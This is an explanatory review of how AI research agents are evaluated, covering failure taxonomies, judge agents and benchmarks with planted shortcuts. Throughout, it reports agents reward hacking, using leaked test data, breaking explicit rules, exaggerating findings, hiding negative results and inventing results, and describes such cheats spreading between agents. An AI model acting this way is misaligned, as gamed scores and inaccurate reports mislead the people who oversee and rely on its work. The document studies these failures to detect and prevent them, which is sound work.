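Jain and Linares compared their spacecraft agent with random search, starting both from the same first experiment. In the rendezvous task, the agent's best run missed the target by 0.094 metres, compared with 0.635 metres for the best of 60 random trials. But the random trials covered a smaller range of training lengths than the agent used, and training length was one of the settings that mattered most. Jain and Linares acknowledge this and call the comparison suggestive.

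The agent's advantage over random search looks clearer on the docking task. None of 24 random configurations both docked reliably and stayed out of a forbidden zone around the other spacecraft, while the agent's final configuration did both with all ten new seeds. Random search turned off an optional safety filter in more than half of its trials, and the spacecraft entered the zone in every one of those. The agent kept the filter on throughout, which is an easy choice for a model that understands what a safety filter does.

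Jain and Linares then undid the agent's changes to see which mattered. Using more example flights and training for longer was enough to meet the docking target. Someone with basic experience of machine learning would probably try those two changes first. A third arm with the filter on, all the examples and the longest training would have tested whether the task needed a search.

Both campaigns ran in what the researchers call blind mode. The agent did not see the target score or the baseline, and its history contained only configurations and their scores. Blind mode prevents the agent from copying a good configuration out of the project files, but not from using what the model learned in training. This will matter for any new comparison on autoresearch, because people have published many successful changes to its script, and a recent model's training data may include them.

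Before each run, the agent also had to write down its hypothesis and a numerical result that would count as failure, much as Zhang and colleagues' agents did on their experiment cards. Counting how often its ideas failed by this standard would help a reader assess its judgement, but an agent can avoid failing by setting an easy standard. In the rendezvous task, a prediction that the error will stay below 20 metres would almost always come true. A reader can usefully compare the agent's predictions with those of a rule that always predicts no change from the current best score. If the agent's predictions are no closer to the results, its explanations add little information beyond the scores.

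## Failures annotated across hundreds of runs

Repeated runs and a conventional baseline can show whether a gain is real, but not why a run went wrong. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 complete research runs and labelled the failures in each. The collection, AutoResearchEval, covers eight model-harness pairings that each attempted the same 100 tasks once. Runs lasted up to four hours and averaged 92 steps. Most of the tasks have no score to improve, and the agent finishes by writing a report and reviewing it.

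### How a published paper becomes a task

Fei and colleagues began with 5,878 papers. A language model extracted seven items from each, including what scientists already believed, the gap or contradiction that prompted the work, the method and the conclusion. The researchers dropped papers that needed a laboratory or private data, and those whose question a single lookup could answer. The agent receives only the earlier belief and the gap, and has to choose the data and method itself. In one task, for example, it has to determine whether studies of cities can use ground temperature as a substitute for air temperature.

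Seventy tasks are open-ended like this one, so the agent gets no signal of whether it is getting closer to an answer. In the other 30, it has a score to beat, for instance at predicting how well a gene-editing guide will work. Fei and colleagues say they report the two groups separately because the groups also differ in subject and kind of discovery. None of the 30 metric-driven tasks comes from a paper that overturned a consensus or explained a mechanism, so a difference in failure rates could come from the science rather than the score.

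The main tables of failure rates combine the 240 metric-driven runs with the other 560, which can hide a large difference between the two groups. In 81 of the 800 runs (10.1%), the agent fitted its answer to the scoring program, used leaked test data or picked out favourable results. If all 81 were metric-driven runs, the rate in that group would be 34%.

Agents on the open-ended tasks could also search the web, and some found the source paper with the published result. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found the paper and noted that its method could be replicated, then used a different method. It still received full marks because its conclusion was in the same direction as the paper's.

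### Forty-five kinds of failure

To build the taxonomy, experts read whole runs without a checklist and grouped the failures they saw until further reading produced no new kinds. They ended up with 45 patterns. Each pattern belongs to one of six stages (planning, literature search, execution, analysis, writing and self-review) or to a group that spans several stages. Each also has one of four root causes:

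| Root cause | Patterns | Share of all labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 12 | 31.0% | The report cites a source that does not exist |
| Depth | 13 | 27.6% | The agent never considers a second hypothesis |
| Integrity | 13 | 33.5% | The agent sets a test that its hypothesis cannot fail |
| Engineering | 7 | 7.9% | The output file is unreadable |

An average run had 16 of the 45 patterns. These were the most common:

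| What happened | Stage | Root cause | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's review named a serious flaw, but the agent did not fix it | Self-review | Depth | 82.5% |
| The report exaggerated findings or hid negative results | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% |
| The conclusion did not follow from the results | Analysis | Grounding | 77.5% |
| The code did not match the method described | Execution | Grounding | 72.1% |
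| The test was circular or relied on a shortcut | Execution | Integrity | 69.0% |
| The metric did not fit the research question | Planning | Integrity | 68.1% |
| The review missed a fatal flaw | Self-review | Depth | 62.8% |
| The report left out a limitation that undermined the findings | Writing | Integrity | 62.2% |
| The agent noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | Analysis | Integrity | 60.8% |
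| Claims in the report had no source in the code or logs | Writing | Grounding | 60.5% |

Crashes and numerical errors ranked only 26th, at 25.8%. Most of the common failure patterns occurred at similar rates with every model, but the rate of invented results differed. Fei and colleagues found them in three of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max.

In one open-ended run, an agent compared how well a simple model and a neural network forecast the energy a building needs for heating and cooling. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent's review called the main finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network would have been the obvious next step.

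This case also shows that the taxonomy's labels overlap. Fei and colleagues label it ignored contrary evidence, which is an integrity failure, but it fits equally well as an unfixed flaw in a self-review, which is a depth failure. The share of failures assigned to each root cause therefore depends partly on which label the judge picked.

Another agent had to estimate hidden physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average over all six. Five of its scores were between −2.4 and +0.9, and the sixth was −12.1. The agent identified the sixth as the main problem, made one attempt at it, and concluded that it could get no further with the data. It then raised an already good score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average, as much as a 3.5% improvement in the worst score would have. Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort, but that is fair only if the agent was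 wrong about the limits of the data.

A third run, with Opus 4.8, compared a chemical model with a control in which the effect should vanish, and the control gave exactly zero. In its review, the agent explained that the sampling method guaranteed this zero, which made the comparison partly circular, but it left the conclusion unchanged. The run received the maximum score on every part of the grading.

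### How Fei and colleagues made and checked the labels

Labelling long runs by hand is slow. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators needed 62.5 hours to mark the one decisive error in each of 170 agent runs, about 22 minutes per run. Fei and colleagues wanted to label every failure in 800 runs, so they had experts label 50 runs and a judging agent label the rest.

Three experts labelled each of the 50 runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After five rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

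κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching decisions and p_e is the share expected if each labeller kept their usual rates but assigned labels at random. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

The judging agent runs on Claude Opus 5. It receives the evaluated agent's code, execution logs, data and report, along with the scoring program and the hidden answer where these exist. It can run code to check a suspicious number, and it must cite evidence for each failure it reports, such as a log line or a file name. In a second pass, a model matches each reported failure to one of the 45 patterns or to none.

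Fei and colleagues compared this judge with a single call to the same model that saw only the transcript:

| | Judging agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Matching decisions on patterns | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| Kappa on patterns | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Kappa on root causes | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Share of its reported patterns that experts also reported | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| Share of the experts' patterns that it found | 80.7% | 63.5% |

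Kappa is 0.75 despite 92.1% agreement because many patterns are rare, and two labellers will often agree by chance that a rare pattern is absent. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 68%.

The judging agent is clearly better than the single call, but it also had the files, the ability to run code and a detailed rubric, and the single call had none of these. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. There is still good reason to want the files because, as *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out, the write-up is the part of a study that an agent can most easily control.

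A smaller experiment tested this kind of judge on runs with known errors. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) froze the files from 16 agent projects, seven with a serious defect and nine without. Simple programs that compared each report's numbers with the logs and looked for suspicious code flagged five of the seven defective projects, one of them for an unrelated reason, and wrongly flagged two sound ones. OpenAI's Codex agent, which read the same files, classified all 16 correctly in each of three attempts. Claude Sonnet missed the same defect every time, a script that divided each data segment's errors by the size of the whole dataset. With only seven defects, the 95% interval for Codex's detection rate runs from 65% to 100%, and the researchers had planted five of the seven themselves.

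Three features of Fei and colleagues' procedure make their percentages less certain than their judge's agreement with the experts suggests:

- The 50 runs used to validate the judge had also helped to refine the taxonomy. Agreement on new runs could be lower.
- An automatic checker normally rejected an analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems, and the judge then had to find at least five more. It also had to list at least three problems with the agent's self-review. Some runs had lower minimums, but a judge that must find problems will find more of them. The average of 16 patterns per run is therefore partly a product of the instructions.
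- The instructions told the judge to treat a flaw that the agent named and did not fix as a failure, which is the definition of the most common pattern.

The quotas did not make the judge use every label. It found invented errors in a self-review in only three runs. Still, the rates are better for comparing models under the same judge than for estimating how often research agents fail in general.

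Fei and colleagues place less trust in the depth category, because labelling it requires judging the agent's reasoning, often without clear evidence in the files. The most common pattern, the unfixed flaw, belongs to this category, though it should be one of the easier depth patterns to check because the review and the unchanged conclusion are both in writing. They publish no agreement figures for individual patterns, so the reliability of the 82.5% figure is unknown.

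### Is a missing habit of self-checking behind every failure?

Fei and colleagues argue that the grounding, depth and integrity failures, which make up 92% of all labels, share one cause, which is that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop". By this they mean the habit of checking their work against the evidence, revising it when it fails the check and asking whether the method was sound. They attribute the problem to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight pairings, but acknowledge that they did not test whether a better harness could make up for it.

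Poor self-checking is common. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a manual reading of 64 attempts at open scientific problems. Agents in these attempts often accepted limited checks as proof that they had met the requirements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in the Claude Code harness, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

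However, the comparison of eight model-harness pairings cannot establish that the models cause the failures, because no model ran in two harnesses. Six models ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. A failure that all six Claude Code models share could come from the models, the harness or the instructions.

The instructions are a plausible cause of the most common failure. Under the published prompt, the agent must reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, add a section naming the weakest point, and describe what evidence would change the verdict. It must also write an honestly hedged conclusion, but the prompt contains no instruction to revise the report after the review, so an agent that only adds the criticism has still followed this part of the prompt.

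An agent that finds fewer flaws has fewer to leave unfixed, so a low rate of unfixed flaws doesn't necessarily show better self-correction. Gemini 3.5 Flash left a known flaw unfixed in 60 of 100 runs, compared with 82 to 92 for the other models, but its reviews were superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8. The share of identified flaws that the agent corrected would be a fairer measure.

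The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) does require the agent to respond to criticism. After the agent finishes a draft, a model from another company reruns the study from its records and writes a review. The agent then has two hours to respond and submit a final version. Over five runs, the agent adopted 29 of the reviews' 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. The study had no comparison runs without the outside review, and it used a newer model than any in AutoResearchEval. Even so, an agent evidently can act on specific criticism when it is told to respond.

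Other harness changes have helped too:

- *ResearchLoop* (2026) blocks claims that lack recorded evidence. This lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.43 percentage points, from about 13% to 5%. The agents also made fewer claims, and the scoring program looked for the same kind of evidence record that the harness demands, so the improvement in the science may be smaller.
- *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent working from a plan never explicitly revised its beliefs, but did so under a procedure that required it.
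- *Vestrum* (2026) compared several kinds of self-check. On one benchmark, checking claims against a replay of the logged data raised the score from 26.7 to 33.3 on validation tasks. Checks that the agent graded itself mostly changed little.

The last result suggests that a useful check uses evidence the agent did not write, and that asking a model to "check your work" is not enough.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of more than 25,000 runs, provides evidence on the other side. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the harness for 1.5%. As with Li's figure for architecture, these shares depend on what the researchers compared. Their three models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both harnesses only passed tool results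 back to the model. Neither harness forced an agent to revise anything, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of how much a harness that does would matter.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days to work on research questions from unpublished papers. R&D World reports that nearly every kind of failure recurred when the team reran one experiment in Codex with a different model, so one badly built harness probably didn't cause the problems. But Codex is an ordinary coding harness, so the rerun is again a weak test of what enforced revision could do.

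An apparent failure of self-checking can arise partly because a test gives agents no way to express doubt in its answer options. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and secretly edited the data. When they removed the evidence for the correct answer, Claude agents stated in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that agents earned for original answers the data no longer supported.

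When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence so that it pointed to a different answer, the extra option did not help. Hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93% on ten tasks. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but when they saw the gene names, they often relied on what they already knew about those genes instead.

A missing habit of self-checking therefore describes many of the failures well but doesn't adequately explain all of them. The description is also so broad that it fits almost any mistake, because a careful enough check would have caught it. Fei and colleagues partly concede the point about the harness when they note that a system could refuse a report until the agent fixes the flaw it has named. By their count, 62% of the depth labels concern judging results, the kind of failure they think an outside check could in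 principle repair. They expect a harness to help less when the agent never thought of a second hypothesis, because it then has nothing to compare.

Researchers could test this directly by restarting a sample of the saved runs just after the self-review and telling half the agents to fix the flaw or withdraw the claim. The other half would get the same extra time but no instruction. If both groups left the same number of flaws unfixed, the case for a deficit in the model would be much stronger.

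### Three meanings of "failure handling"

The 45 patterns describe what was wrong with a run as a whole. A label does not show whether the agent made a mistake once or ten times, or how many mistakes it fixed along the way. For a loop that submits many trials, "good failure handling" can mean that few trials fail, that the agent does not repeat a failure, or that it turns failed ideas into working ones. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so each needs its own count:

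failure rate = trials without a valid score / all trials

recurrence rate = failures whose cause had already appeared in the log / all failures

repair rate = failed ideas that later produced a valid score / all failed ideas

Here is an invented log of 12 trials:

| Trial | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wider layers | Out of memory |
| 2 | Longer warm-up | Valid, discard |
| 3 | Larger batch | Out of memory |
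| 4 | Wider layers, with a smaller batch | Valid, keep |
| 5 | New optimizer | Crash, mismatched array sizes |
| 6 | New optimizer, with the sizes fixed | Over time limit |
| 7 | Second training objective | Out of memory |
| 8 | New optimizer, with faster code | Valid, discard |
| 9 | Lower weight decay | Valid, keep |
| 10 | Gate on attention output | Crash, missing file |
| 11 | Second training objective, made smaller | Out of memory |
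| 12 | Lower learning rate | Valid, discard |

Seven of the 12 trials failed, a failure rate of 58%. Three of the seven failures (trials 3, 7 and 11) repeated an out-of-memory error the agent had already seen, a recurrence rate of 43%. The failures involved five ideas. Two of them, the wider layers and the new optimizer, later produced a valid score, a repair rate of 40%, but only the wider layers were kept.

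This agent repairs individual ideas reasonably well but has not learned the memory limit. Its developer might add an estimate of memory use before each trial. If the agent's seven failures had had seven different causes, the failure rate would still be 58%, but the estimate would have helped with at most one of them.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) suggests a check before each trial to prevent failures and a lasting memory shared between jobs to help agents avoid repeating them. The checks were worthwhile only when trials used a lot of resources. When trials used few, letting a bad change fail and then undoing it was enough.

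Repair often depends on the harness as well. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), removing the component that fixes runtime errors reduced completed projects from ten out of ten to six, even with three attempts at each.

Evaluators should set a few rules for these counts before they read the log. "Out of memory" is a useful cause, but "crash" is too broad because it would group a missing file with mismatched array sizes. Evaluators can start with status labels like those in the Carnegie Mellon harness and get the rest from the error message. To match a repair to the original idea, they also need a record of which trial each new trial builds on, as in the size-limit repair described earlier. *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, a public collection of 558 agent runs, provides the kind of detail these counts require by recording errors and the reasons for revisions at every step.

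When an idea first fails near the end of a run, there is little time left to repair it. One solution is to count only repairs made within five trials of the first failure, and to exclude ideas that first failed with fewer than five trials left. In the invented log, this excludes the attention gate from trial 10, and the repair rate becomes two out of four, or 50%.

A high repair rate is not always good, since some ideas should be dropped after one failure, so the reason for giving up matters more than the rate. In one AutoResearchEval run, GLM-5.2 abandoned a strong image-restoration model because it ran extremely slowly, which the agent attributed to the graphics hardware. The cause was leftover processes from jobs the agent had stopped. It had identified this cause at one point in the log but still finished with a weaker model.

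A repair can also create a new error that is harder to see. Another agent, running on Qwen3.7-max, was measuring the accuracy of a weather forecast when its code crashed because two arrays had incompatible shapes. The agent corrected one part of the formula and the code ran, but another part still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), so every forecast error it reported was too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The main result was 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. This would count as a successful repair in a log of crashes, so an evaluator should recompute at least a sample of the repaired results before reporting the rate of successful repairs.

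## Tests for gains that exploit the evaluator

The agent that miscalculated its weather-forecast errors made an honest mistake. Reward hacking can make a score just as misleading, and it is especially likely in long searches. If one trial in 500 finds a shortcut that exploits the evaluator, a run of 300 trials has a 45% chance (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Because the shortcut improves the score, the loop will probably keep it and build on it in later trials. It looks like any other improvement on a best-so-far chart, so an evaluation needs a separate measure of how the agent obtained its gains.

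### Three tasks with a planted shortcut

One way to get such a measure is to plant a shortcut and count how many agents take it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small prediction tasks. Each provides a table with 50 columns of numbers and a target to predict, in versions of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. The instructions closely follow those of autoresearch, with a read-only evaluator that scores each change on a public test set. Afterwards, the researchers score the final solution on held-out data that lack the shortcut.

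- **Entity overlap.** Rows come in groups of five that share a source, such as one user or device. Every source appears in both the training data and the public test set, but the held-out data contain only new sources.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has four almost identical rows in the training data, with the same target. The held-out rows have no such copies.
- **No signal.** The columns are random and a coin flip decides each label. No honest method can expect more than 50% accuracy, and the right answer is to report that there is nothing to find.

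In the entity task, the target is

y = β·x + b + noise,

where β·x is a weighted sum of the columns and b is an offset that belongs to the source. The sum accounts for about 40% of the variance in y, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. If y has a variance of 1 and the agent estimates the weighted sum perfectly, four possible solutions would have roughly these root-mean-square errors (lower is better):

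| What the solution uses | Public error | Held-out error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The weighted sum | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| What it recalls about each source | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The gap measures how far the public score overstates performance on new data, but a large gap does not show that the solution is bad. The solution in the last row has a large gap and still does as well on new sources as the honest one, so a report should give the held-out score along with the gap.

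### How often agents took the bait

Seven agents each made 180 runs, ten for each combination of task, size and one of two prompts. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the code, the logs and both scores, and judged whether the final solution was a reward hack. The table gives the average of their verdicts.

| Agent's model | All runs | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a validity rule |
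|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate mostly reflects inactivity. It logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. The harness seems to matter less. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4 and Sonnet in a shared harness, their rates moved by less than five percentage points, in opposite directions.

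The rate varied more across tasks than across most of the models. It was 82.5% on entity overlap, 72.5% on near-duplicates and 16.3% on the task without a signal. The overall rate of 57.1% therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks, and would be 77.5% without the third task.

How much of this is cheating is also debatable. The judges were told to count a solution as a reward hack even if the agent had reached it through "ordinary optimization". The ordinary prompt asked for the lowest error and did not forbid either regression shortcut, and common modelling methods can pick up both even when the agent does not intend to cheat. In the smallest version, the 80 training rows come from only 20 sources, far too few to estimate 50 weights well, so an honest agent could hardly make progress. In 43% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a success,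 and in 17% it openly questioned the shortcut's validity.

On the task without a signal, agents often used test labels that the instructions prohibited. The judges were lenient about this too, counting it only when it affected the submitted solution, so 16.3% understates how often agents broke the rules.

The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs (a kappa of 0.87), and a third model, GLM-5.2, found a similar overall rate of 59.5%. People labelled only 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each judge matched the human labels on 19 of the 25 clear cases. A design that needs no judge would be better where possible. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks in a way that lets software detect their use.

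Prasad and colleagues compared logs from runs that had the same model, task, size and prompt. A hacked run had more keeps than an unhacked one about 76% of the time. An evaluation that rewards a high number of keeps could therefore favour the agents that most need an audit.

### What warnings changed

In half of the runs, the prompt included a validity rule that required the agent to discard any gain that seemed to depend on leakage, duplication or entity overlap, and to report the problem. The 54.0% rate with this rule is better evidence of misconduct than the 60.2% rate without it, because using the shortcut clearly broke an instruction.

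The rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that with a drop of 24.4 points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, possibly by chance. Of 552 matched pairs of runs, 55 changed from hacking to not hacking with the rule, 27 changed the other way, and 282 showed hacking under both prompts. The rule often changed how an agent described its solution without changing the solution. In those 282 pairs, the share of agents that openly questioned their method rose from about 10% to 26%.

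Asking for more reflection did not help either. In a smaller test, agents had to mark every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and explain why. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this requirement and 55.6% without it.

Stricter warnings worked better on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Even then, eight models cheated on some tasks they passed, and four models cheated more under a warning than without one. Agents may find a list of forbidden actions easier to follow than a general request for validity, which requires them to recognise the problem themselves, but the tasks and definitions differ too much to be sure.

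### Rates in other settings

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a base language model to do well on a chosen test. The rules banned training on the test data and submitting a different model. A language model audited every run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

The audit found 23 contamination flags across five of the newer agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score (23.2%), received 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The difference between their scores is also within the variation between runs.

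Resetting the scores of flagged runs keeps false gains off the leaderboard, but it makes the average depend on both how well an agent performs and how often its runs are flagged. An agent with moderate, honest results can end up with the same average as a stronger agent that had several runs reset. Publishing the flags beside the scores, as PostTrainBench does, lets readers distinguish the two agents.

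The freedom a task allows may affect reward hacking more than the choice of model does. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 17 models attempt each of 38 tasks once, without telling them to cheat or not to cheat. The reward hacking rate was 30.5% on open-ended tasks covering a whole research pipeline, and 2.9% on "kernel" tasks, which required a specific working program. In the open-ended tasks, agents often controlled part of the evidence for their own results. This could explain the tenfold difference, but the two groups of tasks also differed in subject and in what the agent had to deliver.

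In the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify when the behaviour began, the median starting point was 71% of the way through. Someone who inspects only the first half of a log would miss most cases.

More recent models may cheat much less, at least on everyday work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise; for example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones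 itself.

These scenarios are ordinary agent tasks, such as freeing up shared storage, so the 0.8% rate does not apply to a research loop with hundreds of scored attempts. Running the newest models on the planted tasks would be a better test, and Prasad and colleagues have released the code.

### Cheating that spreads through the record

A shared lineage helps agents learn from failures, but it can also pass on cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. When the record of teammates' work was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen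 an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

The Carnegie Mellon harness keeps a detailed record of failures, which helped an agent repair the oversized z-loss trial. But other agents could learn to break the rules from an equally detailed record of a trial that broke them. A harness could keep the details of ordinary failures and show only a short notice for rule violations, with the code visible only to human reviewers. Vaid's results support removing the example rather than relabeling it, since changing the label had so little effect.

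### What an evaluator outside the agent's reach can prevent

Many exploits become impossible if the agent has no control over the measurement. In a strict version of this design, a trial goes like this:

1. The agent submits its code, and the harness copies it to a clean environment.
2. The evaluator starts and stops the clock.
3. It calculates the score from the finished model or its predictions, and ignores any score that the submitted code prints.
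4. It checks the limits on time, size and accuracy, and compares protected files with the originals.
5. It writes the result to a log that the agent can read but not change.

The Carnegie Mellon harness follows the same principle. Huang and colleagues also recommend recalculating the results independently and using metrics that the agent cannot control.

Software also enforces a rule more reliably than a prompt. In one PostTrainBench run, the agent acknowledged a restriction after about two and a half hours and broke it around the seventh hour. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the model's context window by then.

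The design does not stop agents from exploiting shortcuts in the data. BaitBench has a read-only evaluator, and its agents still hacked more than half of the runs. The design also does not correct a faulty evaluator. In the dashcam campaign, the evaluation used the wrong data split, and protecting that code from the agents would only have preserved the error. Agents can also still overfit to the validation data or make false claims in their write-ups.

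Prasad and colleagues also ran the original autoresearch loop with five agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on strong results or set unreachable targets. They credit the loop's structured process and clear instructions. But the benchmark's instructions copy most of that process, so it can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the language-modelling task offers fewer easy shortcuts, though with only a handful of runs they could also have missed a modest rate of cheating.

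### Gains that break no rule but miss the point

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classifies an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. An agent can avoid cheating by this definition and still produce a gain that nobody wanted. Skipping the validation checks in the CIFAR-10 search is a mild example. The change would pass both an audit for rule violations and a held-out test, so a reviewer would have to consider what the score is for to see the problem.

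When a score stands in for human opinion, researchers can check it by asking people directly. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes such a test. Prolific sells access to panels of study participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents need human judgement.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had 50 trials to tune how a small language model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The metric was how often the trained model agreed with GPT-4's labels on new pairs. After the loop finished, a researcher spent about five minutes asking Opus 4.7 to review the trials and propose something new, which led to two more training recipes. Then 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between answers without knowing which model had written them.

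| Recipe | Metric | Comparisons won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| Loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| First recipe after the human prompt | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| Second recipe after the human prompt | 0.648 | 59.7% |

Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and people's overall ranking of the four recipes, and concludes that the metric is useful but unreliable at the top. With only four recipes, a random order would match people's ranking at least this well one time in six. Adding the untrained model lowers the correlation to 0.60, because its metric score of 0.500 puts it in the middle while people ranked it last.

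The disagreement over the order of the top two recipes is also doubtful. People's overall ranking put the first of the two new recipes ahead, but the second won 52.1% of direct comparisons (interval 43.2% to 60.9%). The participants also judged versions that Prolific had retrained for longer than the ones behind the metric scores, so the extra training could explain some of the mismatch. The study shows that the metric identified the two recipes with clear improvements. Testing whether it can also be used to choose between two good recipes would require more judgements and metric scores for the retrained versions.

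### What to report from an audit

The audited share of keeps is

audited share = keeps that a reviewer examined / all keeps,

and the report should add how many of those failed the review. Reviewers can often examine all of them, since the three Carnegie Mellon searches had only 45 keeps between them. In a much longer run, they can check the largest gains and a random sample of the rest. If a random sample of n keeps contains no violation, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean keeps would leave room for a violation rate of up to 10%.

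For a score where lower is better, the public-to-held-out gap is

gap = held-out score − public score.

The starting recipe needs the same measurement, because the held-out data may simply be harder. If the gap was 0.02 at the start and 0.03 at the end, the search itself added only 0.01. Small gaps are normal. In the planted regression tasks, the median gap was 0.012 for runs judged honest and 1.005 for hacked ones. (The judges saw the held-out scores, so the contrast is not independent proof that their labels were right.)

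The report should count both the disallowed edits that succeeded and the attempts that the harness blocked, and list them separately. A blocked attempt can't change the score, but it shows how the agent might behave under a weaker harness. The report should also name the protected files and settings, because a count of zero means little if the harness wasn't checking them. Even with proper checks, a count of zero doesn't guarantee that the gain is real, since an agent could take either of BaitBench's regression shortcuts without making a disallowed edit.

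## Agents compared with human research on open problems

An audit can confirm that an agent broke no rules, but a specialist may still find the result trivial, poorly tested or already known. Several 2026 evaluations therefore compare agents with human researchers. Some hide a published method and measure how close an agent gets to it. Others give the agent an unanswered question and check its paper against conditions an expert wrote.

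### Rediscovering a hidden method

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent a machine learning method as good as one from a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports its first results. The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is a post-training technique, so it improves a model that has already learned to predict text.

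Epoch AI tested two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to come up with a technique, implement it, run the experiments and write up the result without internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had to beat a strong existing baseline. The main result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent achieved:

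share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's reached 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from reruns that Epoch AI considered out of scope. Excluding the reruns and comparing both methods at similar training times lowered the figure to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

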